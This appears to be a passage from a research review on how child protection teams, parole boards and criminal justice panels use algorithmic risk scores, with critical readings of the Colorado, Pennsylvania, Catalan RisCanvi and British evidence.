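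Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance most. This is open to doubt because, in the groups that talked first, errors fell more after members saw the chatbot's advice than after discussion. Combining the members' separate answers would have produced 38 errors. The groups made 32 after discussion and 19 after seeing the advice. There were also so few groups that one able student could have visibly changed the results.

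Logic puzzles suit groups because a member who sees the solution can usually demonstrate it to the rest. Members of a risk panel cannot demonstrate that someone will not reoffend, so the COMPAS experiment is more relevant to them. It is also much larger, but the puzzle and trip-plan results show that its finding does not hold for every group task.

### A second opinion without the need to agree

Panels expose their members to other people's views and also pressure them to reach a joint decision, and these two influences may work in opposite directions. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested only exposure to another view. In its three experiments, one person made each decision after seeing a machine's recommendation, and could also see a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared alongside the recommendation, people followed fewer of the machine's wrong answers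 but also rejected more of its right ones. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a peer or from another AI model.

Both results are the opposite of what happened in the COMPAS groups. The most likely reason is that a person who disagrees with a colleague's opinion can just decide, while a divided group has to settle the disagreement and can use the score to do so. This is an inference, because the experiments did not compare the two procedures directly. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, over-reliance fell in some cases without a rise in under-reliance. An officer who phones a colleague about a doubtful score might therefore get some of the benefit of a panel with much less staff time, provided she recognises which scores are doubtful.

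### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 add

Many newer group experiments use AI for purposes other than scoring. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups of five and had a language model facilitate their discussion of a hidden-profile problem. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided money between charities, also with a language model as facilitator. Both studies are relevant to how groups can get members to share what they know, but they don't test whether a group accepts a wrong score, because the model guides the conversation without giving a verdict. Researchers have also tried an AI devil's advocate that argues against a recommendation.

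In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams made a guess, saw the answers of two AI systems, and could then accept or reject them. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with slightly more than a third for the human players without AI help and about three-quarters for choosing the better AI on each question. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, but given how much the teams gained, this need not mean that they trusted the AI blindly. The study had no individuals playing alone with the same AI help, so it shows that groups can use good advice well, but not whether they use it better than one person would.

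A study design already used in business research could answer more of these questions. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. A trial of risk scores with the same four arms could measure how often groups agree with a score they have not seen, which the COMPAS experiment had to estimate from individuals. If the trial also gave each group member different facts about the defendant, it would test the kind of panel that supporters of group review have in mind.

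## Child protection teams that discuss a risk score

Researchers have seldom observed professionals discussing a risk score together and then deciding a real case. The best evidence comes from child protection agencies in Colorado, where small teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Much like a risk panel in criminal justice, each team has a few minutes to consider a file of past contacts, an uncertain account of something recent and a computed score. In a large randomised trial, children came to less harm when teams could see the score, even though the teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often. In recorded meetings in another county, teams mostly found reasons to disregard the score.

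### How the trial worked

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review new reports. Each team had about five members from a pool of about 170 workers, and at least one supervisor led it. Typically one member looked up records while another took notes. The team sent an investigator to the family about 30% of the time. Otherwise it closed the report, sometimes with an offer of voluntary help.

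A statistical model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model's AUC was 0.76, a little higher than those of the pretrial tools that American courts use. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection services.

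The model did not use the current allegation. The score could therefore be low for a child with no history, even when the report clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. It could also be high for a child with a long history when the report described nothing that legally counted as abuse. Workers saw examples like these in training, so they knew what the score left out. The tool also made no recommendation.

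The trial covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned each household to have its score shown or withheld, and the household kept that assignment if it was reported again. After a team heard the whole allegation read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score and read it out. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision. Nobody had to consult the score, but the notes record it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

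The same teams decided cases with and without a score, so seeing scores in some cases could have changed how they handled the rest. Raji and Liu raised the same objection to the Dane County trial. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this spillover, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. If teams applied what they learned from the scores to cases without one, Grimon and Mills's trial understates the tool's benefit.

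### Fewer hospital visits, with wide margins of error

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Their index combines six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including urgent admissions, injuries and visits related to drugs or alcohol. Hospitals treat children whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so the trial avoids much of the missing-outcome problem that affects bail research.

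| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Drug- or alcohol-related visits per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

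Children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The average improvement was about 11% of that gap.

Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.099 to a fall of 0.001 for the index, and from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2% for injury admissions. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Other methods of combining them gave similar results, and the weakest was a 13% fall in the number of separate harm-related visits (p = 0.100). The trial found no significant change in new reports to the agency or in removals from home, though it was too small to support firm conclusions about removals.

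A few children may account for most of the improvement. The 60% fall in the number of children scoring in the worst 1%, which Grimon and Mills had not planned to test, amounts to about 20 children. If each group had about 2,340 children, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in the average score is a total of 117 standard deviations. Twenty children who each scored about six standard deviations lower would account for all of it, and scores in the worst 1% ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. The effect could still be real, and preventing extreme harm is the agency's purpose. But another trial of the same size could easily produce a noticeably different figure.

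The estimates have changed since 2024, when an abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* reported a 32% reduction in injury hospitalisations and said that teams with the tool investigated high-scoring children less often. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn the second finding, which came from including 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that didn't consult the tool.

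An unplanned check supports the main result. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, workers tried to open it but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the children assigned to no score, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

### Better choices without following the score

The teams investigated the same share of reports with the score as without it, and they did not shift their investigations towards high-scoring children. A child's chance of being investigated hardly varied with the score, whether or not the teams had it.

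As a rough calculation, suppose a team normally investigates 30% of children at every score, but one time in five it defers to the score by copying a rule that investigates only the top-scoring 30%. (The Dane County judge deferred at a little under that rate.) The team would then investigate 44% of the top-scoring children and 24% of the rest. The trial found no gap close to that size.

Teams improved by choosing different children to investigate among those with similar scores. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, though this is significant only at the 10% level. Random assignment made the groups with and without the score alike at the start, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were sending investigators to the children in more danger. Consistent with this, investigators found injuries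 in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history, which let the team focus more on the new allegation and what had changed. Their evidence comes from the discussion notes, which were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody when the team had the score (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital.

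This account is plausible, but the notes are only weak evidence for it. A word like "prior" could appear because someone was explaining the score. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's past. Discussions did not become significantly shorter, which is consistent with teams spending the saved effort on something else.

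### Would the score have done better alone?

State law ruled out a trial arm in which the score determined the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in one. They applied a hypothetical rule, to investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, to the children whose teams had not seen a score, and sorted those children into four groups.

- If the team and the rule would both investigate, or both would not, the child's recorded harm stands.
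- If only the team investigated, they assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the rule.
- If only the rule would investigate, they reduce the child's harm by an assumed benefit of a visit, R. In symbols, harm becomes max(*y* − R, H), where *y* is the recorded harm and H is the lowest possible value.

For any R below one standard deviation, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, the combination "would outperform" automation in both efficiency and equity, which seems a little strong for child harm. Still, the teams did respectably to roughly match a rule whose results were estimated so generously. The equity claim is better supported, because the rule alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided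 teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those families.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have relied slightly more on the score, for example by investigating every child who scored 20. Among children with that score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score and about 0.1 when it could (p = 0.070 for the difference). A compulsory rule could therefore have protected some badly harmed children before teams had the tool, but teams that could see the score found many such children themselves.

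### Both groups had teams

A team made every decision in this trial, with or without the score. The trial therefore shows that a score can help a team, but it can't show whether a team uses a score better than one person does. A single social worker with the same score might have improved as much or more.

The closest Grimon and Mills come to testing this is a comparison of team sizes, which varied from day to day, mostly between four and six members. The estimated benefit for child health was larger in bigger teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. On some measures, bigger teams reduced disparities between groups of children more. Grimon and Mills caution that team size may not have been random. Even if it was, the effect of going from four members to six would be little evidence about the effect of going from one to five, because a team of four already has most of the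 potential benefits and problems of a group.

The findings on race have a similar weakness. When teams did not have the score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at that level. The rates were comparable when teams had the score. The score may have corrected a large human bias, but the sample had only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

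Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with supervisors instead of screening teams. They gave supervisors in Northampton County a score for a random selection of 4,752 referrals. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Outcomes improved in both Northampton County and Colorado, but the supervisors seem to have moved in the direction of the score, whereas the Colorado teams did not. The supervisors worked in a different agency and were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from working in a team.

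### What teams say when they disagree with the score

The Colorado notes show which words became more common, but not how teams argued. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, which had a similar tool. The transcripts cover 207 reports in 41 meetings, and a randomly chosen subset of the teams could see scores. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a typical report. They discussed the family's history and the new allegation, then reached a first assessment. Teams that could see the score opened it only after this assessment, then made a final decision, which the rules did not let them postpone.

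When the score matched the team's view, members welcomed it and moved on. Someone remarked that one low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that supported its decision.

Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. Another team, unsure whether to investigate, opened the score, found an 8 and took it as a reflection of their own uncertainty. But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years. The screen displayed these probabilities, and the teams discussed only the number out of 20. They seem to have read 8 as close to even odds when it meant a fairly low risk. (A child can of course need a visit without being likely to enter foster care.)

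Members talked most about a score when they disagreed with it, and they generally used the time to explain why it was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report on a child who scored 19 because the earlier concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Some teams guessed the score before opening it, and one worker who had guessed 8 and seen 15 said they would stick with 8.

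Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a member pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. One member, uncomfortable with the score of 20, insisted that somebody talk to the family, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. In both cases, the team reconsidered evidence it already had after seeing the score, much as Grimon and Mills suggest happened in the county they studied.

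The two changes should be compared with the number of cases where a team saw a score that contradicted its first assessment, which was far smaller than 207. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that scores rarely mattered. This is weak evidence because their estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could be three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A weak link also doesn't show that scores had no influence. In the larger trial, the link was about equally weak whether or not teams saw the score, even though seeing it improved their choices.

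The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when few workers understood how it worked, and the teams knew that researchers were watching.

Douglas County began an earlier randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Grimon and Mills, summarising a 2022 version of the results, report that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children, partly because of the pandemic. The trial also assigned the score to a team for a day instead of to a family for good, so a family reported twice might have one decision made with a score and one without, which makes any later difference between the groups harder to detect. Eiermann and colleagues add that teams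 with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger.

### Good judgement or under-reliance?

The Douglas County teams had some sound reasons for resisting the score. The model had no access to the new allegation, so a worker who discounts a low score because a child has just been injured is using information that the score lacks. The team also has to judge whether an investigation now would help, while the score predicts only how likely a removal is. A high score may therefore be a poor reason for a visit if the agency has an open case on the family. In the larger trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have added little.

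Other parts of the transcripts look more like under-reliance. A team that doubts a score only when it differs from the team's own judgment is using the score mainly for reassurance, and will rarely learn anything from it. Some explanations were also based on mistakes about the tool. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Before the tool was introduced, its developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), found that staff were closing reports on many of the highest-scoring children and investigating many of the lowest-scoring ones.

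Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, argue that teams should rely on such scores more. They studied another large western county, where screening teams could see a score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk children and made no difference for high-risk ones. The effect faded even as teams consulted the tool more. They conclude that ignoring the score is a mistake when the new report doesn't substantially change what is known about the case, and suggest that teams could be required to give reasons for closing a high-scoring report.

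Haim and Vaithianathan argue that the score predicts removals better than the teams' decisions do. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the developers, led by Vaithianathan, built the model to predict removals, while the teams were deciding whom to visit. The comparison of mornings with afternoons is also weak. After the tool's introduction, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, at the same average score, so the sessions probably differed in other ways too. Haim and Vaithianathan also say that group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern in this county. They don't test this, and groups in the COMPAS experiment followed wrong scores more often than individuals did.

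Children did better when the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had the score, so those teams' many departures from it more likely reflect good judgement than under-reliance. In Douglas County, nobody has linked the recorded discussions to what later happened to the children, so the same behaviour could have been wise or careless. The misread middle scores and one-sided scepticism suggest that the Douglas County teams were wasting at least some useful information.

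### What would carry over to criminal justice

The most promising feature is that the score and the panel draw on clearly different information. Grimon and Mills suspect that limiting the model to historical information helped, because workers always had important information that the model lacked and knew what it was. This may also be why individual call screeners in another agency resisted wrongly calculated scores. A criminal justice panel could work the same way if its score summarised past convictions and missed hearings while members concentrated on current circumstances, such as a lost home or a new threat. It would gain less if the police and probation officers spent the meeting reciting the convictions behind the score.

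The Colorado tool also gave the child protection teams no default action. The PSA and VioGén both set one, which a panel can easily adopt when its members disagree.

Unlike a multi-agency panel, the teams were made up entirely of social workers from one agency, who all heard the same file read aloud. In that respect they resembled a prison treatment board. The trial didn't test whether a nurse, a housing officer and a police officer would share what each of them knows, or how they would treat a score that one of their own services had produced.

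The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, but in Colorado the investigator has to complete the assessment within 60 days, whereas a wrong high score in court can put someone in jail. Detention also prevents a research trial from observing the outcomes it needs to measure. Panels that protect victims are closer to the Colorado teams in this respect. Hospitals treat victims of domestic abuse whether or not a MARAC has discussed them, so a trial of MARACs could measure harm from hospital records in much the same way.

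## Panels that see risk scores in criminal justice

The evidence on criminal justice panels is weaker than that from the Colorado trial. Two evaluations followed a parole board in Pennsylvania after it began to receive machine forecasts. In Catalonia, prison staff described in interviews what happens to scores that a team is meant to review together. British multi-agency meetings often discuss people whom a risk tool has already sorted, so the tool influences the meeting before it starts. None of this research randomly assigned cases to a panel or a single decision-maker, so it can show how panels use scores but not whether they use them better than one person would.

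### Pennsylvania's parole board

In 2008, after two people on parole shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system. Federal money later paid for a tool to help the state's Board of Probation and Parole recognise dangerous prisoners. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluated this tool, which Berk had helped to build.

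The tool is a random forest, a method in which many decision trees, each grown from a partly random selection of the data, vote on the answer. It gives each prisoner one of three forecasts: no arrest after release, an arrest for a non-violent crime, or an arrest for a violent crime. The board also saw whether the forecast's reliability was low, medium or high, which depends on how far the trees agreed. (Trees can agree and still be wrong, so this is not a measure of accuracy.)

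*An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016) describes two groups of officials who saw the forecasts. Board members, who interview prisoners serving sentences for violent crimes, received them first. Hearing examiners, who interview the other prisoners, began receiving them in March 2013. Both groups had the forecast before the decision, along with the prisoner's file and several older risk tools. They could disregard the forecast because the law required them to use their own discretion.

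While the forecasts were being introduced, some were ready only after the hearing. The delays seemed to have little to do with the prisoners, so Berk could compare cases with late and on-time forecasts almost as if they had been randomly assigned. The main exception was violent convictions, which 54% of prisoners with on-time forecasts had, compared with 34% of those with late ones.

The board released 61% of prisoners without a forecast and 58% of those with one. Most of that difference may come from the imbalance in convictions. The board released about 52% of violent offenders and 62% of others, so a group whose share of violent offenders was 20 percentage points higher would have a release rate about two points lower even if nobody had looked at the forecasts.

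The table shows release rates at first parole hearings for prisoners whose forecasts had high reliability.

| Forecast | Non-violent conviction, forecast late | Non-violent conviction, forecast seen | Violent conviction, forecast late | Violent conviction, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Non-violent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

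Most of these rates moved by three points or less. The exception is the group with a non-violent conviction and a forecast of violence, whose release rate fell from 54% to 39%. Berk doesn't report how many prisoners were in this group, so the drop could be partly chance. It makes sense, though, because a board is already wary of prisoners with a violent conviction and would have learned more from a forecast of violence for the others.

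Elsewhere the forecasts probably repeated what the board knew. They used much of the same information as the file and the older tools, and even when the board couldn't see the forecasts, it released people with favourable ones at a higher rate. The board still paroled about 40% of prisoners with a highly reliable forecast of violence, so it clearly didn't treat the forecast as an instruction.

### How many decisions changed?

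The forecasts could have changed many decisions with only small changes in release rates, if the board released some people because of them and refused about as many others. Berk tried to estimate how many decisions changed, using a statistical model of how the board decided when it had forecasts. For 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts had come late, the model predicted a different decision for 17% of those the board had released and 48% of those it had refused.

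This apparently large effect may be mostly error in the model. With 62% of these prisoners released, the two figures amount to disagreement in about 29% of cases. The model also got about 29% of the board's decisions wrong when it had the right information, so roughly this much disagreement would be expected even if the forecasts had changed nothing.

In a better comparison, Berk and Fink built one model of decisions made with forecasts and another of decisions made without them, then applied both to the same prisoners. The two models predicted different decisions for about 13% of people at their first hearing. Some of this difference must also be noise, since two models built from different cases will never match perfectly. The forecasts may have changed about one decision in ten, but the data are not enough to establish this.

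### A fall in arrests that seems too large

Berk also compared arrests among 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became routine, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of an arrest for a non-violent crime, relative to no arrest, fell by 19%. For violent crime they fell by 34%. From the base rates in the paper, 29% for non-violent arrests and 3.6% for violent ones, this works out as a fall to about 25% and 2.5%. (The paper also mentions that 58% of people released at a first hearing were arrested within two years. This is hard to reconcile with those base rates, so the odds are a safer guide than the percentages.)

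Together, the two falls take about five percentage points off the arrest rate. For better choices by the board to explain this, the people it kept in prison would have to be about 45 points more likely to be arrested than those it released instead. This assumes that the forecasts led the board to replace 11% of the people it would have released, as Berk and Fink's models suggest. The forecasts suggest a much smaller gap. According to Berk, the tool predicted no arrest for 30% of the people who seemed to lose parole and 37% of those who seemed to gain it.

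Berk acknowledges the worry that the result is too good to be true. One possible explanation is that the release data come from the early months, before the board had fully adopted the forecasts, while the arrest data cover a longer period. But Berk and Fink date what appear to be the same hearings to between October 2012 and July 2014, a period that extends well beyond the early months.

Something else may have changed at about the same time, such as how parole officers supervised people. Berk knew of no such change but couldn't rule one out. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) cites this evaluation among the field studies in which it is hard to separate a tool's effect from everything else that happens when an agency adopts it.

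The evaluation is decent evidence that the forecasts didn't make parole more dangerous, and weaker evidence that they made it safer. It doesn't test group review, because the board made the decisions both with and without the forecasts. Comparing board members with hearing examiners wouldn't help either, since they handled different kinds of prisoners. Berk suggests that discussion of the forecasts may have made members look more closely at people without a violent past. This resembles the best explanation for the Colorado results, but Berk didn't study what members said to one another.

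### Catalan prison teams on paper and in practice

RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons, is designed to require a team. The full version uses 43 risk factors to rate each of five risks as low, medium or high. The risks are self-harm, violence in prison, any reoffending, violent reoffending and breach of the sentence (for example, failing to return from leave). Staff need a current result before they can propose leave, a more open regime or conditional release.

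According to the official manual, a lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker each enter facts about the factors in their field. They then meet, led by a specially trained colleague called a validator, and decide which factors are present. The software calculates the five levels. The team can change any level it disagrees with before the validator closes the assessment.

Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, found that the team meeting often doesn't happen. The study consists of 20 interviews, ten with staff from two prisons and the rest with officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. All but one of the team members said the validator rates the factors alone, usually because there is no time to meet. One validator said they did it the way "it isn't supposed to be done". Officials at the service in charge of the tool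 knew this was common.

The interviews aren't meant to represent all Catalan prisons, but the officials' admission suggests that the problem isn't confined to these two. Validators mostly don't know the prisoners, and both of the validators interviewed found it easier to rate factors from their own profession. A psychologist may therefore judge a prisoner's legal history from a lawyer's brief note. Four people contribute information to the form, but nobody has to ask a colleague what a note means or why two notes contradict each other.

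The one exception was a lawyer whose team met in a room with a projector. Members read out their facts and decided together whether each factor was present, and the validator had the last word. This is close to what the manual describes. Because practice varied between teams, two prisoners with the same official level may have had quite different kinds of review.

There is also a little evidence that discussion helps staff find mistakes. Central officials and prison staff hold joint meetings, called clinical sessions, about especially difficult cases. An official told Alemán Aróstegui that these sometimes reveal that an assessment left out important information or rated the factors badly. Supporters of panels expect this kind of benefit, but the sessions cover only unusual cases, and nobody counted the errors.

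### What a 5% rate of changes implies

Critics often cite how rarely staff change a RisCanvi result. Their figure comes from an interview in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, where Jordi Camps, the head of the prison rehabilitation service, estimated that validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. His estimate is not a published count. The Eticas Foundation concludes that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

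That conclusion may be right, but the figure is even harder to interpret than the similar one for VioGén in Spanish policing. Validators usually rate the factors themselves, so they are agreeing with a calculation from their own answers. One validator told Alemán Aróstegui that when a level looks wrong, she first checks whether rating some factor differently would correct it, and changes the level directly only if that fails. If changing a factor's rating corrects the level, the final level still agrees with the algorithm. Two other interviewees described colleagues wording their notes so that a factor would get a particular rating.

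Team members can also disagree with a score and leave it unchanged. All of them said that the score sometimes differs from their own view of the prisoner. Some leave it alone because they attach little importance to it, and others because they think a correctly completed form should stand. For the first group, an unchanged score may mean that they ignored it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

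It also isn't clear whether Camps meant that staff leave 95% of individual levels unchanged or 95% of full assessments. In the first case, staff would alter at least one level in about 23% of assessments, if changes to the five levels are independent. In the second, they would alter only 5% of assessments.

Even on the second reading, the number of changes isn't negligible. According to a critical audit reported by Euronews (2024), RisCanvi affected the cases of about 7,713 people in 2022. If each person is assessed every six months, that makes about 15,400 assessments a year, and changing 5% of them would mean about 770 changes. Catalonia has roughly 100 validators, so each would make about eight changes a year on average.

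The average probably hides large differences. One of the two validators interviewed said that changes were common and becoming more so, in both directions. She raised low levels for sex offenders so that they could enter intensive treatment, and lowered levels that seemed to depend too much on a prisoner's distant past. The other rarely changed a level and had only ever raised one. When the tool showed a high risk of self-harm that her team did not think was real, she left it unchanged.

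If many validators behave like the second, human review can catch some dangerous people the tool missed but can't correct a mistaken "high" rating, so it makes the system more cautious without making it much more accurate.

A change rate of 5% also limits how many errors staff can correct. AlgorithmWatch cites official figures from 2014, when RisCanvi rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. About 82% of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 380 of every 1,000 prisoners were rated medium or high risk and did not reoffend. If staff changed 50 of those 1,000 ratings, and every change correctly lowered one of these 380, about 330 would remain.

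(The prison service has revised the tool since then, and a medium level is not a forecast that someone will reoffend. The Catalan Justice Department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictive capacity robust and comparable to that of similar instruments abroad.)

### How a judge reads a score that nobody changed

The prison's treatment board uses the RisCanvi result when it considers a prisoner's regime or leave. Staff told Alemán Aróstegui that a high risk level doesn't rule out leave if there is a plan for managing the risk, though it can be decisive in cases that involve sexual offences or are likely to attract publicity. Staff seldom discuss a new result until a decision about regime or leave comes up.

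Decisions about longer leave and many disputed decisions go to a judge, who has not met the team and sees only its report. The report often gives the five risk levels without explanation, sometimes as a row of letters such as "M-M-A-B-A", for medium, medium, high, low, high. One psychologist said that staff can't explain the result because they don't know how the algorithm weights the factors.

This creates a problem when a team recommends leave but doesn't change a high risk level. The team may simply think the level is unimportant, but one judge, who knew that teams could correct it, reasoned that if they hadn't, the risk must be real whatever the rest of the report said. Prosecutors reason similarly, and sometimes ask for the level to be corrected before they will accept the recommendation.

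The possibility of group review can thus give a score more authority than it deserves. A judge may take an unchanged level as the considered opinion of four professionals, when one validator may have rated the factors alone and the others may disagree with the result. Not every judge would make this inference, since the judges in the study said they need reasons beyond the score, and two of the three didn't know that teams could change it. But the inference is natural for anybody who has read the manual.

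A court could avoid it by asking whether the team discussed the level and agrees with it. Neither the level alone nor the 95% figure provides that information.

### British panels and the ratings that reach them

MAPPA meetings typically receive ratings that already combine a computed score with somebody's judgement. For registered sex offenders, all 43 police forces in England and Wales use the Active Risk Management System (ARMS). According to Kent and colleagues, a specialist officer considers six risk factors, such as sexual preoccupation, and five protective ones, such as a job. The officer combines these with a computed score from another tool, Risk Matrix 2000, and assigns a low, medium or high priority. A high priority may lead to a referral to MAPPA.

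No formula combines the officer's judgement with the computed score, so two officers can follow the guidance and reach different ratings for the same man. A panel that hears only "high priority" can't tell whether that rating came from the computed score or the officer's judgement. If the officer departed from the score, the panel may never know there was a difference to discuss.

Probation staff bring an OASys assessment, which includes computed predictions of reoffending, but the practitioner also uses professional judgement to choose the final risk band. When police and probation both report a high rating, the two ratings are less independent than they can sound if both rest largely on the same criminal record.

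A national evaluation of ARMS, which Kent and colleagues summarise, found that police and probation tended to work separately, that training varied between forces and that the assessments took more time than some officers had. The evaluation concerned the tool, so it isn't direct evidence about MAPPA meetings. But if the two services assess a man separately, they will probably bring separate accounts of him to the meeting. The panel then has to combine these accounts, a task that was supposed to start during the assessment.

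MARAC meetings are a poorer test of deference to machines. A police officer uses judgement to assign the DASH grade that sends a case there, so panel members who follow the grade too readily are deferring to a colleague.

Some British police forces have built automated risk scores, but the documented ones went to individual officers. *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a 2019 briefing by Babuta and Oswald for the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes two tools then in use. Durham's HART helped officers decide who could join a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. In Avon and Somerset, neighbourhood officers could use their phones to look up an offender's risk profile, which was recalculated daily. West Midlands and Hampshire were developing their own tools.

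An officer with such a profile could easily mention it at a multi-agency meeting. Health and housing staff would hear it as part of the police account, perhaps without learning that software had produced it. A score that reaches a panel this way is less visible and harder to study than one handed out on paper.

The link between score and panel is more explicit in a Catalan programme. Since 2024, teams of psychologists, educators and security staff in eight prisons have worked with inmates at risk of extreme violence, using RisCanvi to help identify them, according to EuroPris, a European network of prison services. The teams can review inmates identified through the tool or other records, but they may not see a violent man with a low score and a clean record. Government sources acknowledged to Ara that RisCanvi sometimes produces false negatives.

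### Advice from 2026

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, has published guidance for agencies that buy or use AI. Its *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies this guidance to three hypothetical cases. The most relevant is about a state prison system considering an AI tool to classify inmates. The cases can show an agency which questions to ask, but because they are invented, they are not evidence of how staff or panels behave.

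The cases build on the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (March 2026), a framework that includes a tool for monitoring systems after their introduction. Records from this monitoring would be useful beyond the agency that keeps them. The Council's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) notes limited shared understanding even of where criminal justice agencies deploy AI tools. Without that understanding, nobody can reliably list the panels that see risk scores, let alone compare them.

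Kent and colleagues give more specific advice on overrides. Their paper, which came out of an Oxford working group of academics and police, lists ten ethical challenges for risk tools, but whether one person or a group should read the score is not among them. The committees they discuss oversee a tool as a whole, for instance by checking its accuracy for different groups of people, and don't review individual cases.

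Their main rule is that staff should override a score only for a specific reason the tool doesn't capture, such as a gang's threat against the person, and should record that reason. Staff also need to know which factors the tool already includes, or they may count them twice, which is especially easy to do on a panel.

The research they cite partly supports this strictness. A 2018 study by Guay and Parent found that clinicians' overrides made a risk tool less accurate overall, although decisions to raise a score predicted reoffending better than decisions to lower one. Other researchers whom Kent and colleagues cite, including some of the group's own members, reply that professional judgement is necessary because tools inevitably miss facts about individuals. Both can be true if staff sometimes have useful information but often override scores without it.

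Kent and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often staff override a score and in which direction, especially overrides that lower it. In Catalonia, such a count would quickly distinguish the validator who changes levels both ways from the one who has never lowered one. It would miss corrections that staff make by rating a factor differently, unless the system also kept the first rating.

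## Delay, passing decisions on and who answers for them

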